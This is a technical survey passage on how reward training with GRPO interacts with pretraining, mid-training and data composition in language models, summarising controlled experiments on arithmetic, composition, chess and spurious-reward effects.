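To tell whether reward training has given a model a new skill, researchers need to know what the model could do before. They can't be sure of this with a model pretrained on web text. If it solves a 12-step problem for the first time after reward training, it may have learned to combine steps it already knew separately, or its pretraining data may have included thousands of similar 12-step solutions. Most developers don't publish their training data, and nobody could check trillions of tokens for everything that resembles a given solution. Researchers can avoid the problem by pretraining a small network only on exercises generated by a program. They then know which steps the training data contained, in which combinations and at what length.

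### Arithmetic just beyond the pretraining range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue, who built the automatic step checker for arithmetic word problems, trained models of this kind with 100 million parameters each. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions, and each problem needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. After pretraining, the model solved nearly every problem in that range at least once in 128 attempts, but only some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. An attempt counted only if it passed the step checker.

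The researchers then applied GRPO to copies of the model, training each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14 or 17 to 20 operations. On problems within the pretraining range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range the copy had trained on. Yue and colleagues had found much the same in web-trained models. On longer problems, though, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than anything this copy had been trained on, so it can't have been recalling whole solutions.

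Training on 7 to 10 operations or on 17 to 20 achieved much less, and the reward in those runs soon stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward training adds ability only at the model's edge of competence, on problems it usually fails but occasionally solves. On much harder problems, there are almost no successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts (a pass@128 of 47%), about 3% of groups of six rollouts contain a success, or roughly 6,000 groups in a run of 200,000. If the success rate is one in a million, the whole run yields about one success.

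This could explain why studies of ordinary maths tests and studies of unfamiliar puzzles have reached opposite conclusions about reward training. Web-trained models have already seen a lot of school and competition maths, so pass@128 has little room to rise on those tests. The researchers advise developers to train on problems at this edge and to retest the pool as the model improves. Problems that were too hard then become learnable, much as easy problems made longer ones learnable in the theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues.

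Another experiment varied the share of harder problems in the pretraining data. Reward training helped most when these problems made up 20% of the data, adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, the final model was better but reward training added less. A small gain can therefore reflect thorough pretraining rather than weak reinforcement.

### How little pretraining is enough?

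The same calculation can appear in a story about zoo animals or one about schools. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems with up to 20 operations and school problems with only two, then ran reward training on an equal mix of zoo and school problems of every length. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to learn longer school problems. At 1%, it learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points across these experiments. In pretraining, the model had seen long solutions only in zoo stories and school stories only in two-operation problems, so reward training must have taught it to combine the two.

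The 1% threshold probably doesn't apply beyond this experiment. When the rare school problems also had up to 20 operations, 0.1% was enough, and reward training on zoo problems alone improved the model's performance on school problems. The experiments also don't show whether the share of the data (1%) or the amount (100 million of 10 billion tokens) matters. These models had seen only arithmetic problems, whereas a web-trained model has seen words such as "school" in many other texts.

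### Mid-training and rewards for steps

Developers can also prepare a model for harder problems by mid-training it on worked solutions. Zhang and colleagues compared this fairly with reward training by giving both the same amount of computation. In a model with P parameters, ordinary training takes about 6P calculations per token, 2P to predict it and 4P to compute the parameter changes. GRPO with a drift penalty takes 10P, because the model must also generate the token (2P) and the frozen reference copy must process it (2P). A token of reward training therefore takes 5/3 as much computation as a token of mid-training.

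Mid-training followed by reward training beat reward training alone by 10.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, when both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14. Using 20% of the budget for reward training and the rest for mid-training gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% for reward training gave the highest pass@1 on longer ones. But at the larger budgets, reward training alone reached the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. Mid-training seems to save computation that reward training would otherwise use before the model's first successes.

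Rewarding correct steps helped too. A reward weighted 0.2 on the final answer and 0.8 on the share of correct steps raised pass@1 on the longest problems by 4 to 5 points. This is partly to be expected, because the test itself required correct steps. The checker also compared each step with the true solution, so the model couldn't exploit grading mistakes as it might with a learned judge.

### Strategy selection and strategy improvement

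*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which reward training can help a model. In strategy selection, a model that already has several strategies learns which to use on which problem. In strategy improvement, it gets better at carrying out a strategy, for example over more steps.

The experiments used a web-trained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. To limit how much ordinary arithmetic could help the model, the problems used a finite field of 11 numbers, where results wrap around as hours do on a clock. For example, 7 + 3 is 10, but 10 + 10 is 9. Every problem also gave the 11 numbers new names in a random order. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and the model had to find the result. Others gave the result instead of the starting number, which the model had to find.

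In one example, somebody adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and gets 3, working modulo 11. Backward solving undoes the operations from the end: 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which wraps around to 10. Forward solving carries the unknown along as x + 3 + 1, then solves x + 4 = 3, which also gives 10. Backward solving is easier here, but forward solving is easier when the problem asks for the result, because it only has to do each operation in turn.

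The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the model on 2,048 worked problems with two to five operations. One copy saw only forward solving, one saw only backward solving, and one saw either, chosen at random for each problem. All three got about 80% of new problems of that length right. GRPO training then used problems with six to nine operations. The table shows accuracy on problems of this length, in percent.

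| Strategies in the examples | All problems, before GRPO | All problems, after | Find the result, after | Find the starting number, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 | 99.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |

With 11 possible answers, random guessing is right 9% of the time, so the copies with one strategy did barely better than chance on problems their strategy didn't suit. The copy with both strategies reached at least 95% overall. It learned which to use within about 40 training steps, then kept improving more slowly at carrying them out. The backward-only copy had just one strategy, so its improvement from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suited that strategy didn't come from learning which one to use.

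Improvement required harder problems than those in fine-tuning. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead ran GRPO on problems with two to five operations, the copies with one strategy got somewhat worse on the longer problems, but the copy with both strategies rose from 47% to 60%, mostly by choosing better between them.

Selection can also change how often a model uses a habit. When 90% of the training problems asked for the result, the model came to solve about 90% of them forward. The growth of rechecking in models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero could likewise come from training on problems where rechecking helps, though the finite-field experiments can only suggest this.

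None of the copies invented the strategy missing from its examples. But the runs used only 1,024 problems, lasted at most 1,000 steps and penalised drift from the starting model. On problems that didn't suit a copy's one strategy, most rewards probably went to lucky guesses. The result is good evidence that varied examples make reward training more effective, and weaker evidence that reward training can't produce a new strategy.

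### Does reward teach a model to combine skills?

Many new multi-step skills combine known skills, with the output of one becoming the input of another. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward training can teach a model to combine skills, using 25 functions that change a string of letters. For example, removing repeated neighbouring letters from "tiheass" and then reversing the result gives "saehit". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model couldn't infer what a function did from its name.

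The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. They showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed. Reward training then used only the functions' names. In the tests, the model had to combine functions it had learned in fine-tuning but hadn't seen in reward training.

Reward training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two functions and near zero on three or more. Training on pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four. On five functions, the pair-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly 1,000 attempts. On one and two functions, the starting model caught up as attempts increased, as base models do on standard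 tests.

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model repeatedly on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems. Its accuracy reached only 15% on two-function problems and never passed 2.6% on three-function problems, compared with 64% and 27% after reinforcement. Both methods trained the model on text it wrote itself, so the source of the text can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the model also learns from wrong attempts during reinforcement. Before training on two-function problems, more than half of its responses to three-function problems ignored the combination, for instance by working out just one function. After reinforcement on two-function problems, none did, and the most common failure was a mistake in applying a single function.

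The skill carried over to the number game Countdown. A model fine-tuned on the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Reward training on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of functions raised it to 35%, without any reward training on Countdown. A model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) later found the same dependence on combined problems in a different setting. They trained models to update lists, search trees and other data structures. In a single-step problem, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined problem, it would then have to delete the first number and insert 5 at position 1, which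 gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

Rewarding models for solving combined problems improved their performance on those problems and on single steps, while rewarding only single steps did little for combined problems. The difference was largest when the model had to build several partial results and merge them later. In that setting, all the models got nearly all single steps right, but the accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the combined problems grew longer.

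He et al. give two reasons: errors accumulate over a chain of operations, and the chain produces lists and trees unlike those in the single-step problems. The comparison is somewhat biased towards combined training, because both versions trained for the same number of steps but each combined problem gave practice in several operations.

Training on combined problems also helps larger models with maths. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.

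Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* describes Countdown solutions as trees. Models learned balanced trees early, such as (8 − 2) × (5 + 1), where the work divides evenly between two branches. Trees with most of the work on the right, such as 40 − (6 × (2 + 1)), remained difficult, perhaps because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the 40 before working out the rest. Still, reward training let models use tree shapes they hadn't seen in training.

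### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies seem to contradict these results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also chained finite-field problems, so that the answer to one part became an input to the next. When the fine-tuning examples included chains of two parts, reward training greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five. Without those examples, the same reward training had no effect, although the model could do each part separately.

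Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs of separate maths skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. The model got much better at many of the separate skills, but its scores on the combined problems mostly rose by a few points or not at all. In one case, it learned to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, but got no better at finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

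| Task | Combined examples in fine-tuning | Problems in reward training | Effect on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| String functions | None | Single functions | Almost none for three or more |
| String functions | None | Two functions | Three functions: 5% to about 30% |
| Finite-field chains | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| Finite-field chains | None | Three to five parts | No gain |
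| *OMEGA* maths skills | No fine-tuning | Separate skills | Usually little or none |

The *OMEGA* result is the easiest to reconcile with the others. Its reward training contained no combined problems, and as Yuan and colleagues point out, their own model also failed to combine functions when its reward training had none. *OMEGA* also required a harder kind of combination. A model can combine string functions by applying one after the other, but running its two learned procedures in sequence won't find the common divisor of two polynomials. Accuracy on combined problems still rose by 7.5 and 15 points in the two best pairs of skills, and replacing either skill with a less closely related one reduced the gain.

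The finite-field result conflicts more directly, because that reward training did use combined problems. The most likely explanation is that the finite-field model faced a larger gap between what it could already do and the easiest problems in reward training. It went straight from single parts to chains of three or more, while the string model started with pairs, many of which it could already solve at least once in about 1,000 attempts. The fine-tuning examples with two parts may have mattered mainly because they brought the longer chains to the edge of what the finite-field model could solve.

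Lucky guesses could have made matters worse, as they probably did for the models trained only on 14-step equations. A random guess is right one time in 11 in the finite field, while a correct string is almost impossible to guess. Yuan and colleagues also used a model five times as large and about 50,000 training problems instead of 1,024. A direct test would be to train the finite-field model with rewards on two-part chains without first showing it worked examples of them. If distance is the explanation, the model should learn these chains and then move on to longer ones.

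The string model may also have had more exposure to combining functions than the table suggests, because Llama's pretraining data includes computer code, where one function often takes another's output. Fine-tuning on single functions could have taught the model to ignore everything else in a problem, in which case reward training partly restored an old skill. The models of Zhang and colleagues had no unknown pretraining data, but they had seen combinations of up to ten operations before any reward. So these experiments show that reward can extend and transfer the ability to combine skills, but not that it can teach a language model to combine them for the first time. The one-layer networks started from nearly random weights and learned to follow chains, but their task was much simpler.

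### Sudden late learning

A more detailed reward can sometimes get learning started even when a model seems unable to solve any problem of a certain kind. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write its solutions in a programming language the researchers had invented, so it can't have seen such solutions in pretraining. In one group of puzzles, the program had to accept a tape only if it contained a given pattern of colours.

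A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. GRPO that rewarded only fully correct programs also failed, despite sampling 768 attempts per training step, which suggests that the true success rate was extremely low.

The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, when almost no programs were fully correct. They switched back at that point to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Sun, Cao and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

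Like the abrupt jumps that Huang and colleagues analysed, this rise can happen without a sudden insight. In the two-strategy model, if careful work always succeeds and guessing always fails, the probability p of careful work grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², which is about 60,000 times as fast at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces this ratio to about 4,000. A model can therefore improve steadily for hundreds of steps before its accuracy rises noticeably.

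Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder group of puzzles, the model passed a slightly larger share of tests but never found a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles was an alternative, but its success depended on the kind of puzzle. Practice in matching repeated colour patterns led to near-complete success on the original puzzles, while similarly difficult practice in reading the colours as binary numbers did not.

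The same researchers found one case where training on separate skills was enough for the model to combine them. They rewarded the model for writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity, moving boxes and several balls. Before this training, the model almost never solved problems that combined two features. Afterwards, it solved 60% to 70% of the problems for some combinations it hadn't trained on. The researchers attribute the difference from *OMEGA* to the kind of combination, since a programmer can often merge two pieces of simulation code without a new method. The computer also carries out the steps once the program is written, so errors don't accumulate as they do when a model tracks every state in text.

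In both studies, training did not teach the models to solve problems that called for a new method. The bouncing-ball model still scored near zero on special cases such as perfectly repeating paths. In *OMEGA*, reward training mostly left accuracy near zero on maths problems where the practised method was useless or far too slow. On one set of matrix-rank problems, accuracy fell by 30 points from about 70%, apparently because training had strengthened the familiar method. Both models were small, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and were trained on a few thousand problems at most.

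## What in the pretraining data makes reasoning possible?

Reward training can only strengthen reasoning that a model sometimes produces, and language models first learn to produce it by predicting text. In the controlled experiments, researchers wrote worked solutions into the pretraining data. Web text is much messier, yet models pretrained on it can often work through several steps before any reward training. Researchers variously attribute this ability to which facts appear together in the text, how often the text demonstrates a method, how often its writers check their work, or simply how much text there is.

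### Facts that appear close together

Writing out steps helps a model even though it adds no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that it helps because text is local, meaning that a document usually covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France rarely mentions the capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use the connection between Paris and its climate, which it has seen many times.

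A small example shows the effect in numbers. Let A, B and C each be 0 or 1. B equals A 90% of the time, C equals B 80% of the time, and A affects C only through B. The training data shows A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A model that has to give C immediately can only use C's overall frequency, which is 0.5 if A is 0 as often as 1. If it writes B first, it writes B = 1 in 90% of attempts and then gives C = 1 a probability of 0.8. In the other 10%, it writes B = 0 and gives C = 1 a probability of 0.2. The average over many attempts is 0.74, which is the correct probability. But a single attempt gives either 0.8 or 0.2, so one chain of thought can mislead when the links are uncertain.

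Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for longer chains. Their ideal model sees only neighbouring pairs, and its training objective also biases it towards treating all values as equally likely. Suppose that, for each link, the model puts 90% of the weight on the true probabilities and 10% on an even split. The weights multiply along the chain, so the estimate through B, which uses two links, is 0.81 × 0.74 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.69. This is still much closer to 0.74 than 0.5 is. Over ten links, only about 35% of the weight would remain on the true probabilities.

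To test the idea, the researchers built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 two-valued variables linked at random. For each world, they trained a transformer with 33 million parameters on a million short lists of variables and their values. Each list covered one neighbourhood of linked variables. In every world, 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same list, and in the test the transformer had to predict one variable in such a pair from the other.

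The model predicted these pairs much better when it could first write down other variables it chose itself. It did about as well as when the researchers chose the best intermediate variables for it, but irrelevant ones did not help. The advantage depended on the training data. When the lists grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the model had no reliable links to chain together. When each list contained nearly all the variables, intermediate steps made little difference. For related pairs that appeared together in the local lists, direct prediction was already almost perfect.

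Local data also let the model learn from fewer tokens. When it reasoned in steps, it reached its best accuracy after about 200 million tokens. A model trained on data that showed nearly everything at once, including the test pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to match that accuracy by direct prediction.

These results explain why steps can help a model trained only to predict text, but they explain less about how a model comes to write the steps. Each training list began by naming its last variable, so a model that kept adding variables until it reached the target was only continuing the format it had learned. Web text doesn't train a model so directly to fill in the missing link before answering. Reward could teach a model to do this, because the steps satisfy the condition in Hanna and Corrado's theorem that the existing policy already does better after writing them.

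### Documents that demonstrate a method

Answering the climate question requires two stored facts, whereas arithmetic requires a method that works on numbers the model may never have seen together. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) searched for the pretraining documents that influenced both kinds of answer in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

The direct way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer would be to delete it, train the model again and compare. That is far too expensive for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model instead, by calculating how the log-probability of the answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training:

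influence = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

−∇L is the direction in which learning from the document pushes the parameters, and ∇f is the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. H measures how firmly the training data as a whole holds the parameters in place, and its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the parameters are hard to move. A document has a large positive influence if learning from it makes the answer more likely.

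Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 that needed reasoning, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. Ranking every pretraining document for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

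For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even when the researchers counted intermediate results scattered over several documents. A search of part of the sample did find documents containing answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents ranked below the top 500.

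The influential documents for reasoning questions more often showed how to do the calculation. One was JavaScript code that computes a slope as (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1). Documents explaining this method in code or mathematics were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This overlap was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning.

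Code seems to matter more than its share of the data suggests. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied ten times as many of the top documents for reasoning as chance would predict. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so these results don't show that adding code always helps.

The main weakness is that a random sample of 2.5 billion tokens could easily have missed rare documents. If the models relied on those, the rankings would list only documents of minor importance. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the top documents were so clearly relevant and partly because subtraction with small numbers is a common topic. The method also leaves out the attention layers and the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. The study covers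 only three simple kinds of mathematics that the models already did well, so it doesn't rule out memorised answers to well-known test problems.

An influence score only estimates what a change in the data would do. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the most influential fine-tuning examples and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, which is some evidence that the scores reflect causal effects. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) changes the pretraining data directly, using sequences generated by simple algorithms, and finds that specific types of these sequences improve particular algorithmic reasoning skills.

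### Checking and backtracking

A model that can carry out a method may still stop after one failed attempt. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the number game Countdown. Most players find a solution by trying a combination of numbers, noticing that it misses the target and trying another.

In one experiment, two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of reward training, Qwen2.5 reached about 60% and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose.

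Gandhi and colleagues then used another language model to count four habits in the responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any training with rewards, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often than even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, in which backtracking was still rare. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the improvement.

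For a better test, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions before reward training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions and was instructed to display particular habits in them. With this preparation, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples contained all four habits, reward training made checking and backtracking more common and the other two rarer. Llama scored about 30% to 35% when the examples had an empty chain of thought or placeholder text as long as the real solutions.

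In another version, every example solution was wrong but still showed the habits. Llama did just as well after reward training as it had with correct examples. This makes sense if the examples only need to make the habits common enough to be rewarded, since the model can then learn from later rewards when each habit leads to a right answer. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain plenty of correct arithmetic, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy in training examples is generally irrelevant.

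The placeholder texts are an incomplete control because they also lacked arithmetic, so the habit-rich examples could have helped just by showing Llama how to write out a Countdown solution. A second experiment mostly addresses this objection. The researchers searched mathematical web pages for the habits, which were infrequent even there. They selected one set of pages with the habits and one almost without them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both as questions with a line of thought and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. Under reward, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen after mid-training on the habit-rich set, but improved little after mid-training on the other set.

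So a small amount of text can prepare a model for reward training, much as 1% of the pretraining data was enough in one of the arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue. But Countdown is an unusually favourable case, because trial and error works well on it and it requires hardly any mathematical knowledge.

### Mid-training for harder mathematics

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two base models on school and competition mathematics. Under GRPO, Qwen improved substantially, while Llama gained little on most tests and got worse on GSM8K. Llama typically began its responses with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

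The researchers then mid-trained copies of Llama on up to 20 billion tokens, each on a different mixture, and repeated the reward training. The first row of the table shows Llama without mid-training. FineMath and MegaMath are collections of mathematical web pages.

| Mid-training material | Result of reward training |
|---|---|
| None | Little or no gain, repetitive responses |
| FineMath-4plus | Marginal gain, repetitive responses |
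| MegaMath-Web-Pro | Large gain |
| MegaMath with 10% short worked solutions | No improvement over MegaMath alone |
| The same, with 1% instructions and replies | Better after 200 steps, steadier response length |
| MegaMath with 10% long worked solutions | Larger gain, but sudden drops in accuracy and surges in length |
| The same, with 1% instructions and replies | Better after 150 steps, but still unstable |

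The long solutions often included reflection and backtracking, so their benefit fits the findings on Countdown. They also brought the instability, which the researchers reduced by changing the prompt and gradually raising the length limit. The difference between the two collections of web pages is harder to explain, because both are mathematical and the copies trained on MegaMath were only slightly better before reward training. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to clean up the text for their own larger version of MegaMath, and some of the benefit of such data may come from learning how a stronger model explains things.

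Reward training worked better still with more mid-training, up to 100 billion tokens, often even when the model's scores before reward training hadn't visibly improved. The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly web text, followed by 20 billion with more worked solutions. After reward training, the Llama models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. So more next-token prediction on suitable text could supply whatever Llama lacked. But training on 220 billion tokens also teaches a lot of mathematics as well as habits, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

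### When to introduce worked solutions

Developers usually add such material between pretraining and reward training. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with spreading the material across both phases. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and a fixed set of worked solutions to logic puzzles, totaling 510 million tokens. In the staged version, the solutions came in a separate stage before reward training. In the mixed version, they appeared during the last part of pretraining and again during reward training.

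Before reward training, the staged model was more accurate than every mixed model on puzzles of familiar sizes, but the mixed models had kept more of their general abilities. After the same number of reward updates, the best mixed models were more accurate than the staged one, including on puzzles larger than any in training. As in the OctoThinker experiments, accuracy before reward training was a poor predictor of accuracy afterwards.

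The advantage of mixing is limited. With the same total computation, the staged approach was more accurate at intermediate budgets. The researchers also tried more mixed settings than staged ones, which gave mixing more chances at a high score. In a second experiment, they trained a 760-million-parameter model on mathematics with rewards and mixed in up to 5% ordinary mid-training data. Its mathematical accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly, although the largest shares of this data gave the highest pass@k. The added data mainly helped the model retain what it already knew.

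### How much pretraining?

All these experiments change the kind of text. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the kind of data fixed and changed the amount, using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used GRPO to train them on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

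Reward training is expensive to repeat, so the researchers ran it on four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, starting from networks at different points in pretraining. The 36 runs fit a joint scaling law, a formula that predicts accuracy on puzzles of medium to high difficulty:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is accuracy, measured as pass@1. C is the computation used for reinforcement, and C₀ is a reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. L is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting human games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. f is the accuracy when C equals C₀, and g is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in C.

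Lower pretraining loss predicted higher accuracy after reinforcement. The fitted curve for accuracy at loss L is roughly f(L) = 0.03 + 130 e^(−12.85 L), so a fall in loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted accuracy from about 14% to 24%. The rank correlation between loss and accuracy grew stronger with more reinforcement, rising in magnitude from 0.93 to 0.99.

More pretraining data predicted faster gains. In the formula, g grows with the logarithms of both T and N, but more strongly with T. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement.

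The law predicted the results of runs left out of the fit to within about 2 percentage points, or 1 point when the researchers supplied the measured pretraining loss. When they left out all 680-million-parameter runs, the typical error rose to about 5 points. Predictions for much larger models would be even less reliable.

A straight line in log C can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%. Shen and colleagues derive it as an approximation to an S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025 for a single model under reinforcement:

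R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^γ)

R₀ is the accuracy before reinforcement, and A is the ceiling, the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited reinforcement. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and γ sets how steep the curve is. The slope is proportional to the share of the gain already made times the share remaining, so it is small at both ends, like the factor p(1 − p) in the two-strategy model. This complicates the finding about speed, since a model with little pretraining that improves slowly may still be on the flat early part of its curve and could speed up later.

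Only the 20-million-parameter runs went on long enough to estimate the ceiling. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. If they are right, reinforcement couldn't fully make up for weak pretraining at this size. Even so, for the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation for reinforcement rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Pass@16, however, hardly changed during reinforcement in the larger models, while more pretraining often raised it.

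### What reinforcement did to the chess moves

Chess has few enough legal moves that researchers can follow the probability of each one. On easy puzzles, reinforcement mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already rated as likely. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement then made the correct move the most likely, although another wrong move kept a substantial probability.

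In a fine-tuned model tested by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement changed move probabilities differently in different positions, so uniform sharpening, as in power sampling, doesn't describe its effect well. They raised the fine-tuned model's move probabilities to the single power that best matched the same model after 750 steps of reinforcement. That power, 1.35, closed only 17% of the gap between the two.

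Ordinary sampling could still produce the rare correct moves. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 28% of groups of eight rollouts. Raising the probability of such a move is therefore good evidence that reinforcement does more than strengthen a model's most likely choices, but it doesn't show that reinforcement can find moves the model almost never samples. The 5% threshold also refers to the fine-tuned model, so some of these moves may have been more or less likely after pretraining alone.

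To test whether the pattern holds for language, the researchers pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. They saved 14 versions between 10 and 200 billion tokens, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reward training on maths problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again reached higher accuracy after reward training, and accuracy rose faster in versions pretrained on more text.

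All the versions in this check came from one training run, so loss fell as the amount of text rose, and we can't separate their effects. Memorised test problems could also contribute to the pattern in mathematics. That explanation is much less likely in chess, where the researchers removed every pretraining game that passed through a test position.

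## Why can random rewards raise test scores?

Memorised test problems may also help explain why random rewards can raise test scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and decided each reward by a coin flip. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, yet the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

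The first version of the paper also gives results for three other rewards. The model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | The starting model's most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
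| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers helped because many of them were close to the right ones, so the model had to do much of the reasoning correctly to match them. This doesn't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't depend on the model's answer.

Random rewards did little for most other models. Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse, and even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly only with the other four rewards. Much of the research on reward training uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Since random rewards can raise that model's score by 21 points, a 20-point gain from a new kind of reward is poor evidence that the new reward works. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer and one that trains on a single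 problem. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. Karan and Du's comparison of power sampling with GRPO on MATH500 also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Correct rewards still had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### A low starting score and a useful habit

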